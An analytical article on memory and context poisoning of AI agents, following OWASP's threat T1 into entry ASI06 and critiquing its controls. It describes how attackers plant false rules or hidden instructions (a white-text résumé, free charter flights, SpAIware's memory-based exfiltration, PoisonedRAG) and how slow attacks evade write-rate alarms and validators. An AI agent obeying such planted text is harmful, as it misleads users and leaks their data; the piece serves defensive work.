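# Memory poisoning in OWASP's agentic AI guidance, from threat T1 to ASI06

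## February 2025: memory poisoning is defined as threat T1

Memory poisoning is an attack on the information an AI agent stores and uses to make decisions. The attacker inserts a false record or hidden instruction, and the agent later acts on it as if it were trustworthy. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance, labelled the attack T1 in its February 2025 guide to threats facing AI agents. In December 2025, OWASP covered it in entry ASI06 of a new Top 10 of risks for agentic applications.

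OWASP is known mainly for its lists. The original Top 10 covers web applications. The LLM Top 10, first published in 2023 according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, covers software that runs on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes how the LLM list grew into a wider GenAI Security Project, with separate groups for red teaming, threat intelligence, agents and other areas. By September 2026, OWASP (2026) counted more than 30,000 project members on LinkedIn, though the contributors to its agent guidance number in the hundreds.

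OWASP (2024) announced its group for agents, the Agentic Security Initiative (ASI), in December 2024. In the announcement, it warned that persistent memory opens new attack surfaces, particularly when an agent also draws on outside databases and live data, and promised to put particular emphasis on long-term memory in future guidance.

The first result was OWASP's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025). OWASP dates this Threats guide 17 February 2025 and presents it as the first in a series. It is a threat model, a structured account of what can go wrong in a system and what to do about it, for developers, architects, testers and security staff. It covers only threats that are new with agents or take a different form in them, and refers readers to OWASP's other lists for the rest. This scope explains most of T1's boundaries. OWASP (2025) later described the taxonomy as "the first of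 its kind", though the guide credits earlier work, including that of the US standards institute NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, and a vendor-led taxonomy.

### How an agent remembers

An agent is software in which an LLM works out the steps toward a goal and carries them out. OWASP describes three core capabilities: planning, memory, and the use of tools such as a web browser or an email account. The LLM itself retains nothing between calls. Apart from what it learned in training, it can use only the text in its context window, which is limited in size. The surrounding software therefore provides memory by saving some text and later adding it back to the context window.

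Short-term memory lasts for a session. It holds the user's messages, the results of tool calls and the agent's own notes, which the software feeds back into the context window at each step. When a session outgrows the window, the software typically drops the oldest material or condenses it into a summary. Long-term memory is kept in external storage and remains after the session ends. For example, an agent might save a user's preference for aisle seats. Weeks later, the software looks up the entries that seem relevant to a new request and adds them to a new context window.

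Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works in much the same way with documents. The software splits a collection into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning close together. It stores these in a vector database. To answer a question, the software converts the question into an embedding too, finds the nearest passages and adds them to the model's input. People usually load the documents into a RAG library, while an agent writes to its long-term memory as it works. But one database can hold both, and the model receives both as plain text in its context window.

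That last point makes the attack possible because an LLM has no firm separation between data and instructions, so text that arrives as data can steer it. This is called prompt injection, and it is direct when the attacker types the text to the model and indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* describes a job applicant who hides a line in white type on a white page, telling the model to ignore its instructions and recommend the candidate. The screening system stores the résumé in its RAG database. When a recruiter asks about the applicant, the system retrieves the hidden line with the rest of the text, and the model follows it.

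An injection that stays in the context window ends with the session. If the agent saves it to long-term memory, every later session that retrieves the entry repeats the attack, with no further effort from the attacker. In *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, Schneider describes this as a change from a transient exploit to "a durable control channel". The delay also makes the attack harder to investigate. A monitoring system detects nothing odd at any single moment, and a security team cannot work out how far the damage extends if it does not know that the incident began months earlier. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the ASI, illustrates the mechanism with Google's Gemini. An attacker supplies text written so that Gemini will add it to long-term memory, and weeks later the assistant is still giving wrong answers and following the attacker's direction.

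### What T1 covers

In the guide's main table, OWASP defines memory poisoning as exploiting an AI's short-term and long-term memory systems to "introduce malicious or false data and exploit the agent's context". It names altered decision-making and unauthorised operations as consequences. Torkura (2025) reproduced this definition word for word in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling*, a slide deck of 4 April 2025, so the definition predates the guide's December revision by months. OWASP's fuller description, including the boundaries and most of the scenarios, is quoted here from that revision, version 1.1, and some of it may be newer than the February text.

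T1 was the first of fifteen threats, numbered T1 to T15. The numbers are only labels, and OWASP's table has no severity column. The newsletter *Agent Security*, written by securedgenai, added its own ratings, which listed T1 as a high risk and among the first four threats to address.

OWASP arranged the threats along a path of six questions to help teams find the ones that apply to their systems. The first question is whether the agent determines its own steps. The second is whether it relies on stored memory for decision-making, and if it does, the team considers memory poisoning and cascading hallucination attacks. The remaining questions cover tools, authentication, human involvement and multiple agents. The memory question is a little misleading. A team whose agent has no long-term store may well answer no and move on, although the definition of memory poisoning also covers the short-term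 memory that practically every agent has.

OWASP's fuller description treats the two kinds of memory separately. Attacks on short-term memory exploit context limits to make the agent repeat a sensitive operation or load manipulated data. Attacks on long-term memory plant false information that persists across sessions. They can corrupt a knowledge base, expose sensitive data or help an attacker gain privileges.

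OWASP then names two routes for the attack. Where each user's memory is kept separate, the attacker uses direct prompt injection. For example, a customer might get a company's agent to store something untrue. Where several users or agents share the same memory, the attacker corrupts the shared store and affects people who never had any contact with the attacker. The first route reaches fewer people, but it can still do harm because the victim can be the company that runs the agent.

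### Where OWASP drew the boundaries

The LLM Top 10 already had an entry on poisoning when the Threats guide came out. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers manipulation of the data used for pre-training (a model's general education), fine-tuning (its adaptation to a particular task) and embeddings. In the guide, OWASP classes this as static data poisoning and reserves T1 for "real-time poisoning of persistent agent memory". The year in the code matters because the 2026 edition of the LLM Top 10 moves data and model poisoning to fifth place and vector and embedding weaknesses to ninth, according to both Real Python and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

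The distinction between static and live data is sound. Someone who poisons a training set has to reach the data before the developer trains the model, and the developer at least has a pipeline in which to look for tampering. Someone who poisons memory can do it through ordinary use of the finished product. Sotiropoulos gives a reason to expect more memory poisoning: the industry increasingly adapts agents by adding to their memory instead of retraining the model, which moves the risks of fine-tuning from a controlled pipeline into live deployments. OWASP also advises developers, as a countermeasure in LLM04:2025, to keep user-supplied information in a vector database, where they can adjust it without retraining. That is reasonable advice for keeping bad data out of a model, but in an agent it creates the sort of live, writable store that T1 is about.

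OWASP defines T1 to include short-term memory, but mentions only persistent memory when distinguishing T1 from LLM04:2025.

OWASP found it harder to separate memory poisoning from attacks on RAG. Its description of T1 calls LLM08:2025 relevant, because vector databases that hold long-term embeddings allow an adversary to tamper with what the agent recalls. Elsewhere in the guide, OWASP classes RAG security as a foundational LLM issue, declines to cover it in detail and refers the reader to LLM08:2025. So a poisoned vector database falls under T1 when it serves as the agent's memory and under LLM08:2025 when it serves as a reference library, but in a real system the same database may do both. The white-text résumé shows how similar the two cases are, since a hostile text enters a store, stays there, and misleads the model when the software retrieves it. OWASP also applied the distinction inconsistently.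 In version 1.1, one scenario for T2, Tool Misuse, describes an attacker who plants crafted content in a vector database and thereby, in OWASP's words, poisons "the agent's long-term memory". Torkura had already combined the two in April 2025, by illustrating T1 with a link to AgentPoison, a research attack on both agent memories and RAG knowledge bases. OWASP included RAG stores in the category when it wrote ASI06.

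The other threat under the memory question is T5, Cascading Hallucination Attacks. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model produces by itself. It cascades when the agent saves the statement, retrieves it later as fact and builds on it, or passes it to other agents that do the same. T1 differs from T5 in that an attacker supplies the falsehood instead of the model making it up. Two of OWASP's examples of T5 blur this distinction. In one, an attacker slips false product details into a sales agent's responses, and the details accumulate in long-term memory. In the other, an attacker implants a false treatment guideline in a medical system. Both examples also fit the definition of T1, and classifying them there would not change the recommended controls, since OWASP prescribes the same set for both threats.

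T1 covers false information stored in an agent's memory, while false information in messages between agents falls under a separate category, T12 (Agent Communication Poisoning).

### The four scenarios

OWASP attaches four short scenarios to T1. They are illustrations. None names a victim or reports how often the attack succeeds.

In the travel booking scenario, an attacker repeatedly reinforces a false pricing rule until the agent's memory records chartered flights as free. The agent then books flights without payment. This fits the definition because there is a false record, a store that keeps it and an unauthorised operation that results. As early as 17 April 2025, Palo Alto Networks (2025), a security company that sponsors the ASI, used a travel agent that books flights at no cost as its example of memory poisoning. The scenario assumes a careless design, since a booking system that took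 its prices from a fare database instead of the agent's memory would not give the flights away.

The context window exploitation scenario fits T1 less well than the others. An attacker splits an attempt to gain administrator rights across several sessions, so that the agent never has enough of the exchange in view to recognise the attempt. The attack depends on the agent forgetting, and nothing false enters memory. Each fragment may be an accurate record of a harmless-looking request, so a check on the stored content would find nothing to reject. One could defend the scenario's place under T1 by citing the second half of the definition, about exploiting the agent's context, but OWASP joined the halves with "and", and the first half requires malicious or false data. The scenario also conflicts with the usual lesson of T1, because an agent that remembered more across sessions would be harder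 to fool in this way. The weakness is real, but it would fit better under T3, Privilege Compromise.

In the third scenario, an attacker gradually alters the memory of an AI security system, "training it to misclassify malicious activity as normal", so that cyberattacks go undetected. Whether this is T1 depends on what "training" means here. The attack is memory poisoning if the system compares new events with a stored record of normal activity, but it belongs with LLM04:2025 if the system updates the model itself on recent events. The first reading is more likely because OWASP refers to the system's memory.

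In the fourth scenario, an attacker plants incorrect refund policies in a memory store shared by several customer service agents. The agents apply and reinforce the false policies, causing financial losses for the company and disputes with its customers. Of all the scenarios, this one shows most clearly why isolation matters, because a single bad entry misleads agents that the attacker did not attack directly.

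### Three example systems

The guide closes with worked threat models for particular kinds of system, and T1 appears in all three of those in version 1.1.

An enterprise copilot is an assistant with access to an employee's email, files and calendar and to internal systems such as customer records. In OWASP's example, an attacker poisons the copilot's memory through indirect prompt injection, and the copilot then leaks data every time the employee uses it. The harm comes from an instruction rather than a false fact, which the word "malicious" in the definition allows for. The attacker is an outsider whose text reaches the copilot in something it reads, such as an email. The most realistic of OWASP's examples therefore uses neither of the two routes in its description, direct injection and shared memory. A reader who relied on the description alone could conclude that isolated memory is safe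 as long as the user is honest.

OWASP acknowledges that its home camera example is hypothetical. Commercial cameras already use AI to detect people, and OWASP imagines LLM agents managing the whole system. An attacker repeatedly feeds the agent false sensor readings until it learns to treat suspicious activity as normal, so a break-in raises no alarm. The attacker manipulates what the agent perceives without injecting a prompt, and the agent's memory accurately records the false readings.

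In the expense example, an agent reads employees' claims and routes them for reimbursement. An attacker repeatedly submits fraudulent claims with slight changes. The agent flags them at first, but it adapts to what it has processed before, so it comes to treat the pattern as normal and eventually approves such claims permanently. OWASP adds that the attacker combines this persistence with context window exploitation, but doesn't explain how the two work together. The example fits the definition of memory poisoning because the claims are false. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the memory store, though, since the agent treats its own past decisions as evidence of what an acceptable claim looks like.

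## The controls OWASP listed against T1

The guide's main table lists six controls for T1: validation of memory content, session isolation, authentication for access to memory, anomaly detection, regular "sanitization" of the store, and snapshots for forensic analysis and rollback. These controls were already in the first version of the guide, since Torkura copied them in April 2025.

OWASP details the controls in Playbook 2, "Preventing Memory Poisoning & AI Knowledge Corruption", which also covers T5. This section discusses the version 1.1 text. In that version, Playbook 3 covers supply chain compromise, which was not one of the original fifteen threats, so OWASP changed at least some of the playbooks.

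Playbook 2 has three steps, which OWASP labels proactive (prevention), reactive (response) and detective (monitoring). Some controls do not match their step's label. The reactive step includes monitoring for unexpected updates, and the detective step includes preventive limits on the use of unverified information. The controls are easier to follow when grouped by what they act on.

| Acts on | Proactive step | Reactive step | Detective step |
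|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to memory | Content scanning, trusted sources only, source attribution, validation and truth-checking before saving | Alarms on unexpected or unusually frequent changes | Truth-checking against established facts |
| Reading from memory | Session isolation, access limited to the current task, access logging | Alarms on unauthorised access | Limits on low-trust inputs, analysis of access patterns |
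| Keeping memory | Cryptographic validation, retention limits | Repeat validation and truth-checking | |
| Repairing memory | | Snapshots, rollback | Lineage, version control |

OWASP describes each control in a sentence or two and does not explain how to build it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has more detailed guidance for its own agent memory service, which shows how many of these controls could be implemented.

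OWASP's travel booking scenario, with its false rule that chartered flights are free, is a good test of the controls. OWASP doesn't explain how the rule gets into memory, so this example assumes a common design in which, after each conversation, the software asks an LLM to pick out facts worth keeping and saves them to that customer's long-term memory. An attacker with an ordinary customer account mentions in several chats that chartered flights are free, and eventually the software saves the claim as a fact.

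### Writing to memory

Content validation means checking a proposed entry before the software saves it. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* describes three layers. A schema check rejects entries with the wrong fields, types or lengths, a content filter screens for prompt injection and banned material, and a contextual check tests whether the entry fits the current task. The schema check could stop the attack if the company limits memory to details like seat and meal preferences, because a price would have no field. The content filter would probably miss it, since "charter flights are free" contains no instruction. The contextual check would probably miss it too, because prices are a natural subject in a conversation about travel.

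The checks also have to cover every route into the store. Besides user messages, AWS lists tool results, messages from other agents, and consolidation, in which the software merges or summarises what it already holds. Consolidation is a particular risk because each of the attacker's remarks may look harmless, and the false rule may appear only when the software combines them. AWS recommends a second check before consolidation, but a check on the merged entry would be more likely to catch this attack.

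Source attribution means labeling each entry with its source. The surrounding software should write this label, because an attacker could persuade the model to write a false one. The company could then accept prices only from its fare database and reject any that came from a customer. This fails if the label is lost when entries are summarized. If the software records the agent as the source of the summary, a customer's claim is stored as the agent's own knowledge.

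The software also has to enforce the rule, because only warning the model is much weaker. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your Agent's Memory Is a Software Supply Chain* reports a test in which a warning that stored context came from another agent cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The foundation considers this a large improvement but far too weak to serve as a security boundary.

OWASP asks for "multi-agent and external validation" before the software saves changes that will persist across sessions. The proposed entry would wait until another agent and an outside source had approved it. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* describes a version in which a second model receives the original context and the first model's output, and returns a confidence assessment. The weak point is the original context, because it contains the attacker's text. A conversation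 that misled one model into accepting that charter flights are free may well mislead another, especially if the company uses the same model for both jobs. A validator that receives only the proposed entry and the company's price list is harder to mislead. A plain lookup in the fare database is better still, because the attacker's text can't change the result.

OWASP includes "probabilistic truth-checking" in all three steps but does not define it. The term probably means that the software estimates how well a claim agrees with trusted sources and saves it only if the score is high enough. AWS offers a similar grounding check, which scores a model's output against a reference text and rejects or flags anything below a set threshold. The claim about charter flights should score badly against the price list. But much of what an agent remembers, such as a customer's preference for aisle seats,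 has no reference text. A threshold strict enough to keep out falsehoods would therefore also block many useful memories.

In the detective step, OWASP suggests comparing new knowledge with "previously established facts". This comparison could help the attacker if those facts come from the agent's own memory, because the first false entry would then support the next one.

OWASP also recommends flagging memory that changes unusually often, and AWS suggests an alarm for frequent writes from a single agent. Such an alarm might catch someone who repeats the claim fifty times in an afternoon, but it could miss someone who mentions it once a week, because that looks like a regular customer. If the agent serves thousands of people, their normal traffic could hide even the fifty repetitions. The alarm would work better if it counted repeated claims from each customer instead of total writes.

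### Reading from memory

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* explains how session isolation can work. The developer divides memory into named partitions, such as one for each customer. When the agent looks something up, the software fills in the current customer's identifier. A separate permission system rejects requests for partitions the agent isn't allowed to use, even if the agent gets a name wrong. Agents can share some memory, such as product information, but only where the developer allows it.

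Isolation would keep the false rule away from other customers, but the attacker would still get the free flights, because the attacker is a customer and the rule is in their own partition. A design that carried nothing from one session to the next would prevent the gradual build-up, but it would also remove long-term memory. OWASP asks only that the agent not carry over "unintended knowledge" between sessions, and doesn't explain how the software should recognise it.

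Authentication has a similar gap. The attacker has a genuine account and never touches the database, and the agent saves the rule using its own valid credentials. Authentication does help against an attacker who tries to edit the store directly. It is on OWASP's short list but not among the controls in Playbook 2.

Limiting the agent to memories relevant to its current task wouldn't help much either, because a rule about prices is relevant to a booking. OWASP says this control is meant to prevent unauthorised extraction of knowledge, so it mainly protects confidential information.

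The most promising control on reading is to keep low-trust inputs out of decisions. The agent could store a customer's belief that charter flights are free without using it to set a price. This requires a reliable source label, and the software has to leave the claim out of the context window when the model makes the decision, because a model that can read the claim can still act on it.

### Stopping the booking

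Playbook 2 includes no control that applies to the booking itself. In Playbook 3, OWASP tells developers to require explicit user approval when an agent uses a tool for a financial function. That approval would not stop the attack in the travel example, because the user is the attacker and would approve a free flight. An employee would have to give the approval, and would need to see the price and where it came from.

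A booking system that took its prices from the fare database and issued no ticket before payment would prevent the loss even if every control in Playbook 2 failed. OWASP's advice to combine the playbooks with ordinary software security and access controls allows for such measures, but OWASP doesn't apply that advice to the scenario. AAIF states the principle more directly, saying that a memory good enough to help write an explanation is not necessarily good enough to authorise a change to a live system.

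This defence depends on having an authoritative record to check the memory against. An airline has one for fares, but an office assistant that remembers how a client likes to receive documents may not, so controls on writing to memory matter much more there.

### Keeping memory

Cryptographic validation lets the software detect changes to a stored entry. In the method AWS recommends, the software uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the entry and stores the code with it. When the agent retrieves the entry, the software calculates the code again and compares it with the stored one. If an intruder has edited the entry without the key, the codes will not match. OWASP's *Agent Memory Guard*, a later open-source tool, uses hashes (digital fingerprints) to detect changes to entries that should stay fixed.

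A matching code shows that nobody has altered the entry since the software signed it, but the entry can still be false. The travel agent saves the false rule through its normal route, so the software signs it like any other entry and the code matches every time. The control could even make matters worse if developers treated a matching code as evidence that an entry was true.

Retention limits delete entries after a set time, which restricts how long a false rule can do harm. They also delete accurate memories, and an attacker can renew a false claim by repeating it. OWASP recommends setting the limit according to how sensitive the information is. That makes sense for privacy but is a poor guide to poisoning risk. A rule about flight prices isn't sensitive, so it might stay in memory for years. A limit based on the source would suit this attack better, with unconfirmed claims from customers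 expiring soonest. The software would also have to delete any summary based on an expired entry, or the false rule would survive in the summary.

OWASP recommends repeating the validation and truth-checking on entries already in the store. This gives the company another chance to find the rule, for example after it connects the checker to the price list. These repeat checks may be what OWASP means by sanitization, a term it uses in the short list but not in Playbook 2. They have the same weaknesses as the original checks, and rerunning the same validator on the same evidence is likely to repeat the mistake.

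### Repairing memory and stopping the spread

Once the company discovers the false rule, it needs to find out how the rule got in and what it has affected. Version control keeps the earlier versions of each entry. AWS's service, for instance, marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them, so an investigator can reconstruct the changes. Lineage tracking records how one piece of knowledge led to another, so it could connect the rule to the attacker's chats and identify any later entries that depended on it.

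Snapshots are copies of the whole memory at particular times, and rollback restores one of them. Choosing the right one is difficult. If the attacker built up the rule over three months, last week's snapshot contains it too. A snapshot from before the first chat would be clean, but restoring it would erase three months of genuine customer preferences. With good lineage records, the company could remove only the entries that came from the attacker. Rollback also can't recover the cost of flights that customers have already taken.

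OWASP calls for "AI-generated memory snapshots". If that means the agent should write them, it is an odd choice, because a poisoned agent might leave something out or describe it wrongly. The storage software can copy the data exactly without a model.

The rule may also have spread by then. If the travel agent passed it to a refund agent that saved its own copy, rolling back the travel agent's memory would leave that copy in place. OWASP recommends limiting the spread of knowledge from unverified sources, which again depends on accurate source labels. AWS adds a "circuit breaker" for hallucinations that would also suit poisoning. When the software detects a false statement, it flags everything the agent saved during the current session and tells other agents to discard context that may be corrupt. This would contain a sudden error well, but it depends on detecting the false statement first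 and would miss most of an attack spread over many sessions.

### Choosing among the controls

OWASP doesn't rank the controls in Playbook 2 by priority, give their costs, or measure how well they work. Costs vary widely. An expiry date may be a single setting, while having a second model review every proposed memory adds a delay and a charge each time. AWS does rate the risk of leaving out its own practices, as high for isolation and input validation and medium for hallucination checks, but the best order depends on the system. Isolation would not prevent the loss in the travel example, but it would be one of the first things to fix in OWASP's scenario of customer service agents with a shared refund policy.

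Some of these omissions are reasonable given the guide's purpose. OWASP describes it as a "threat-model-based reference" and advises readers to choose a threat-modelling method that suits their organisation. A team can still use a list without priorities to find controls it has overlooked, and in February 2025 there was little experience with agents to measure. But OWASP also promises something "practical, and actionable", and a team that opens a playbook will expect to learn what to do first.

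Playbook 2's lack of any test is harder to excuse. OWASP introduces threat modelling through four questions, the last being "Did we do a good enough job?", and the playbook gives a team no way to answer it. AWS recommends simulating memory poisoning to see whether the isolation controls work. For the travel company, a fuller test would send the claim about charter flights through every route into memory, both in one afternoon and over several weeks, and then try to book a flight.

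## September to December 2025: T1 becomes ASI06

In mid-September 2025, OWASP's entry on memory poisoning had a number and a title, but its file on GitHub, where OWASP drafts many of its documents in public, still held template text such as "Example 1: Specific instance or type of this vulnerability". On 17 September, *Update ASI06_Memory_and_Context_Poisoning .md* (Beck, 2025) replaced the template text with a first draft. This became pull request 718, a proposed change that other contributors could comment on before OWASP accepted it. Beck noted that the team had done most of the work in a Google Doc, so the GitHub discussion begins partway through the drafting.

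The first draft gave four examples. The first was RAG poisoning through a false wiki page, a break-in to the vector database, or a document that an ordinary user uploads. The second was poisoning of context that several users share. In a later revision, Beck explained that an attacker could find such a system by opening two accounts and noticing that replies in one reflect what was typed in the other, and could then plant false content through the normal chat window. The third example was a backdoor, a stored instruction that does nothing until a trigger phrase appears. In the fourth, one bad entry spreads between agents or makes an agent leak data.

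Beck took most of the prevention advice from Playbook 2. On 22 September, after a round of review, Beck removed two of the playbook's controls (lineage tracking and truth-checking against trusted sources) and added human approval of an agent's actions. Three days later, Beck added the T1 definition word for word, along with a remark that being listed first in the Threats guide does not make memory poisoning the most important threat.

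A reviewer noticed that Beck had deleted the template's heading for attack scenarios and asked for it back. The reviewer also wanted a sentence linking the entry to each of OWASP's existing frameworks. By 9 October, *ASI06* (Beck, Habler and Mohsin, 2025) included both. It reused the four T1 scenarios and added some detail. The detail helps most with context window exploitation, where it confirms that the attack relies on forgetting rather than on a false record. The attacker starts with small requests for more access, which the agent refuses. Once those refusals have dropped out of the context window, the agent becomes more willing to agree.

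The draft's links to other threats are less careful. It connects ASI06 to T4, T5, T6 and T12, and redescribes each in terms of memory. It calls T4 "memory consumption overload", but in the Threats guide T4 is Resource Overload, an attack that exhausts a system's computing capacity. The memory involved there is a computer's working memory, which has little to do with what an agent remembers. The draft describes T12 as the poisoning of shared memory, although the guide defines it as the manipulation of messages between agents. T6, which concerns an agent's goals and planning, fits better, since an attacker can change a goal that the agent has stored.

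The draft also refers to the AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. An agent's use of memory and its awareness of context are among the factors that raise a score, so the same flaw can score higher in an agent with memory.

### Drift without an attacker

Two review comments took the draft beyond T1. In the first, Mohsin proposed "temporal drift monitoring", which means watching an agent's behaviour, goals and plans for gradual change. For example, a travel company could ask its agent for the same quotation every week and investigate if the price changed but the fare database had not. This could catch an attacker who repeats a false claim once a week, whom an alarm on frequent writes would miss. But an agent that learns its customers' preferences is supposed to change, so somebody still has to decide which changes are bad. Mohsin also recommended clearing memory at regular intervals,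 as software clears a cache of temporary files.

The second comment proposed "cognitive drift" as a cause of failure, in which an agent's memory slowly departs from reality. This can happen when the software blurs details by merging old entries, when a summary of a long chat includes something the model made up, or when two agents confirm each other's mistakes. It can also happen when outdated embeddings retrieve the wrong passages, or when a team repairs a poisoned store but misses part of it. The commenter stressed that such drift is unintentional and can bring down a system "without a clear attacker".

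Beck, Habler and Mohsin accepted both proposals. Cognitive drift became the fifth example in an entry whose title still contained the word "poisoning". The draft keeps "unintended" but omits the comment's explicit contrast with direct attacks, so a reader could easily mistake drift for another form of attack.

### The published entry

OWASP (2025) released the Agentic Top 10 on 10 December, less than three months after Beck's first draft of ASI06, and credited input from over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies.

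The published category covers more than remembered facts. *Memory & Context Poisoning Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide to the category from the training company SecureFlag, lists conversation history, summaries, long-term memory, embeddings and RAG content as context that an attacker can poison. The harm comes later, when the agent retrieves the poisoned material and trusts it.

A prompt that affects only the reply to it belongs under prompt injection. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* counts an injection as memory poisoning if it persists after the session ends. That leaves it unclear how to classify an instruction in the third message of a long conversation that still affects the thirtieth. Velida, in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, treats this as ASI06, and T1 would have covered it as short-term memory. Whether later replies reuse the instruction is a better test than whether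 it outlasts the session, because a session can last minutes or weeks depending on the product.

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a security vendor's summary, lists five common patterns: poisoned RAG stores and embeddings, poisoned context shared between users, content crafted to be summarised into memory, long-term drift, and the spread of contaminated memory between agents. PointGuard AI attributes drift to "repeated small taints", which suggests contaminated input, whereas the October draft also blamed degraded embeddings and faulty summaries. Indusface, another vendor, places misbehaviour that develops without an attacker under ASI10, Rogue Agents, although that category is a poor fit for an agent whose only fault is a bad summary.

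The travel booking scenario also appears in ASI06. PointGuard AI mentions it alongside "cross-tenant vector bleed", which T1 did not include. A tenant is one customer of a service that many customers share. If tenants' documents are stored in one vector database and the software searches by similarity alone, one tenant's passages can appear in another tenant's results. An attacker could use this to insert text into another tenant's results or to retrieve that tenant's data.

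The links to the LLM Top 10 also changed. The October draft named prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, and numbered the latter LLM06, which does not match the 2025 list. PointGuard AI links the published entry to prompt injection (LLM01), data and model poisoning (LLM04) and vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM08), which better match a category that begins with RAG poisoning. Of the three, only prompt injection keeps its number in the 2026 list that Real Python gives, so anyone who uses the mapping should include the year.

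### The nine guidelines

The developer Velida quotes OWASP's nine prevention guidelines and applies them to a health-tracking chatbot. Most restate T1's controls, but several are new.

| Guideline | What OWASP recommends | What is new compared with T1 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline data protection | Encrypt stored and transmitted data, and give each component only the access it needs | Encryption |
| Content validation | Scan memory writes and model outputs with rules and AI before saving | Explicit mention of model outputs |
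| Memory segmentation | Separate users' sessions and subject areas | Separation by subject area |
| Access and retention | Accept only authenticated, curated sources, limit access to the task, and keep sensitive data for less time | Little |
| Provenance and anomalies | Record sources and look for suspicious updates | Little |
| Self-reinforcing memory | Stop the agent's own output from entering trusted memory automatically | The whole guideline |
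| Resilience and verification | Test with attacks, keep snapshots and versions, and have people review high-risk actions | Attack tests, human review, trust scores, a separate namespace for each tenant |
| Unverified memory | Delete it after a time | Expiry based on verification |
| Retrieval by trust and tenancy | Require two signs of trust before using high-impact memories | The two-factor rule and the decay of low-trust entries |

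The ban on automatic re-ingestion addresses the loop described in T5, in which an agent saves a false statement and later reads it back as fact. OWASP calls this "bootstrap poisoning". It can begin with an attacker's lie or the model's own mistake, so the ban still covers some of the unintentional drift described in the October draft.

Teams will find this guideline hard to follow literally, because when an LLM picks out what to remember, nearly every memory is the agent's own output. Even a saved chat contains the agent's output, and Velida points out that the model's earlier answers return to its context when a user reopens the conversation. OWASP bans only automatic entry into trusted memory, so the software could save the model's summary as untrusted and keep the original source label on each claim.

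Expiring unverified memory corrects a weakness in Playbook 2, which based retention on the sensitivity of the data. Under the new guideline, a false fare would disappear while a confirmed one remained. Deciding who may verify what is difficult. A customer can confirm a preference for aisle seats, which would merely be annoying to lose after ninety days, but must not be able to confirm a price.

The last guideline changes how the software chooses memories. Ordinary retrieval ranks entries by how closely they match the question, which favours an attacker who writes a close match. If the software multiplies the match by a trust score, a planted fare with a match of 0.9 and a trust score of 0.2 scores 0.18. It loses to an entry from the fare database with a match of 0.7 and a trust score of 0.9, which scores 0.63. For high-impact memories, OWASP also recommends two factors, such as a good provenance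 score and a tag showing that a person has checked the entry.

In Velida's code sketch of this, trust decays by about 1% a day, so a fully trusted message falls below a threshold of 0.5 after roughly seventy days unless a person has verified it. But new messages start with full trust, and under the sketch's two-factor rule, a message less than 24 hours old does not need human verification. An attacker's message would therefore pass on the day it arrived, which makes age a poor substitute for verification.

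The guidelines also add two measures missing from Playbook 2: testing the system with attacks and requiring a person to review high-risk actions.

The new list is weaker in one respect, because the truth-checking that Beck removed in September did not return as a separate guideline. OWASP now advises scanning for "malicious or sensitive content", but the false statement that charter flights are free is neither malicious nor sensitive. Human verification could catch it, but only if someone checks that memory. Lineage tracking is also missing, so a team cleaning up after an attack would find it harder to identify the entries that the agent built on a false one.

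### A broader category

Renaming the category from "Memory Poisoning" to "Memory and Context Poisoning" brought RAG fully into it. Under T1, OWASP had referred readers to LLM08:2025 for most questions about RAG security. The résumé with hidden white text now fits ASI06 whether the database serves as a memory or a library.

There is a good case for a single category, because a team can protect documents and memories in the same way, by checking what goes in, recording where it came from and keeping each customer's data separate. With two categories, two teams might each protect only half of the same database. A broad entry can also cover storage that isn't usually called memory. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), the entry's co-lead includes local configuration files and hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in an agent's work, and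 describes the central issue as untrusted input that an agent "carries forward".

The argument against this grouping is that one label now covers problems with different remedies. If an intruder edits the database, the team should fix access and check for tampering. If a customer lies to the agent, the team needs to verify claims, because access isn't the problem. If an old embedding retrieves the wrong passage, the team should rebuild the index, and looking for an attacker would waste time. A report that a system "has an ASI06 problem" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

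The wider entry also overlaps more with its neighbours. Indusface separates ASI06 from ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, by saying that ASI01 redirects the agent in real time, including through content an attacker planted beforehand. A poisoned document in a RAG library can fit both entries, because it is planted beforehand and also corrupts a store. An analyst could classify it as ASI06 based on the document, or as ASI01 based on what the agent did after reading it.

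MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, has a neater arrangement. Its *AI Agent Context Poisoning* is about as broad as ASI06 but has separate subtechniques for memory and for the current conversation thread. OWASP could similarly have labelled each cause within its entry. The broad category is useful at the start of an investigation, when nobody knows why the agent is misbehaving, but the team needs the narrower labels to choose a repair.

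### The attacks behind the entry

In its launch post, OWASP matched most of the ten entries with a known case and presented these cases as lived experience rather than theory. For ASI06 it chose the "Gemini Memory Attack", and said only that memory poisoning had changed behaviour long after the first interaction. This delayed effect matches Sotiropoulos's Gemini example and supports OWASP's decision to stress persistence. But the post doesn't say who carried out the attack or whether it harmed anyone, and a researcher's demonstration would be weaker evidence of real-world harm than a crime.

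The newsletter innerloopai describes Johann Rehberger's SpAIware demonstration of September 2024, in which an injected prompt was stored in ChatGPT's long-term memory and secretly sent out every later conversation until someone deleted the memory by hand. Rehberger showed this five months before OWASP published T1, so the threat was already practical when OWASP named it.

The October draft relied on academic research from 2024. Its first reference was PoisonedRAG, an attack that corrupts the knowledge a RAG system draws on. The planted passage must resemble the question closely enough for the software to retrieve it, and must then cause the model to give the attacker's answer. Retrieval by similarity alone is therefore risky, which is why the last of the nine guidelines adds trust as a ranking factor.

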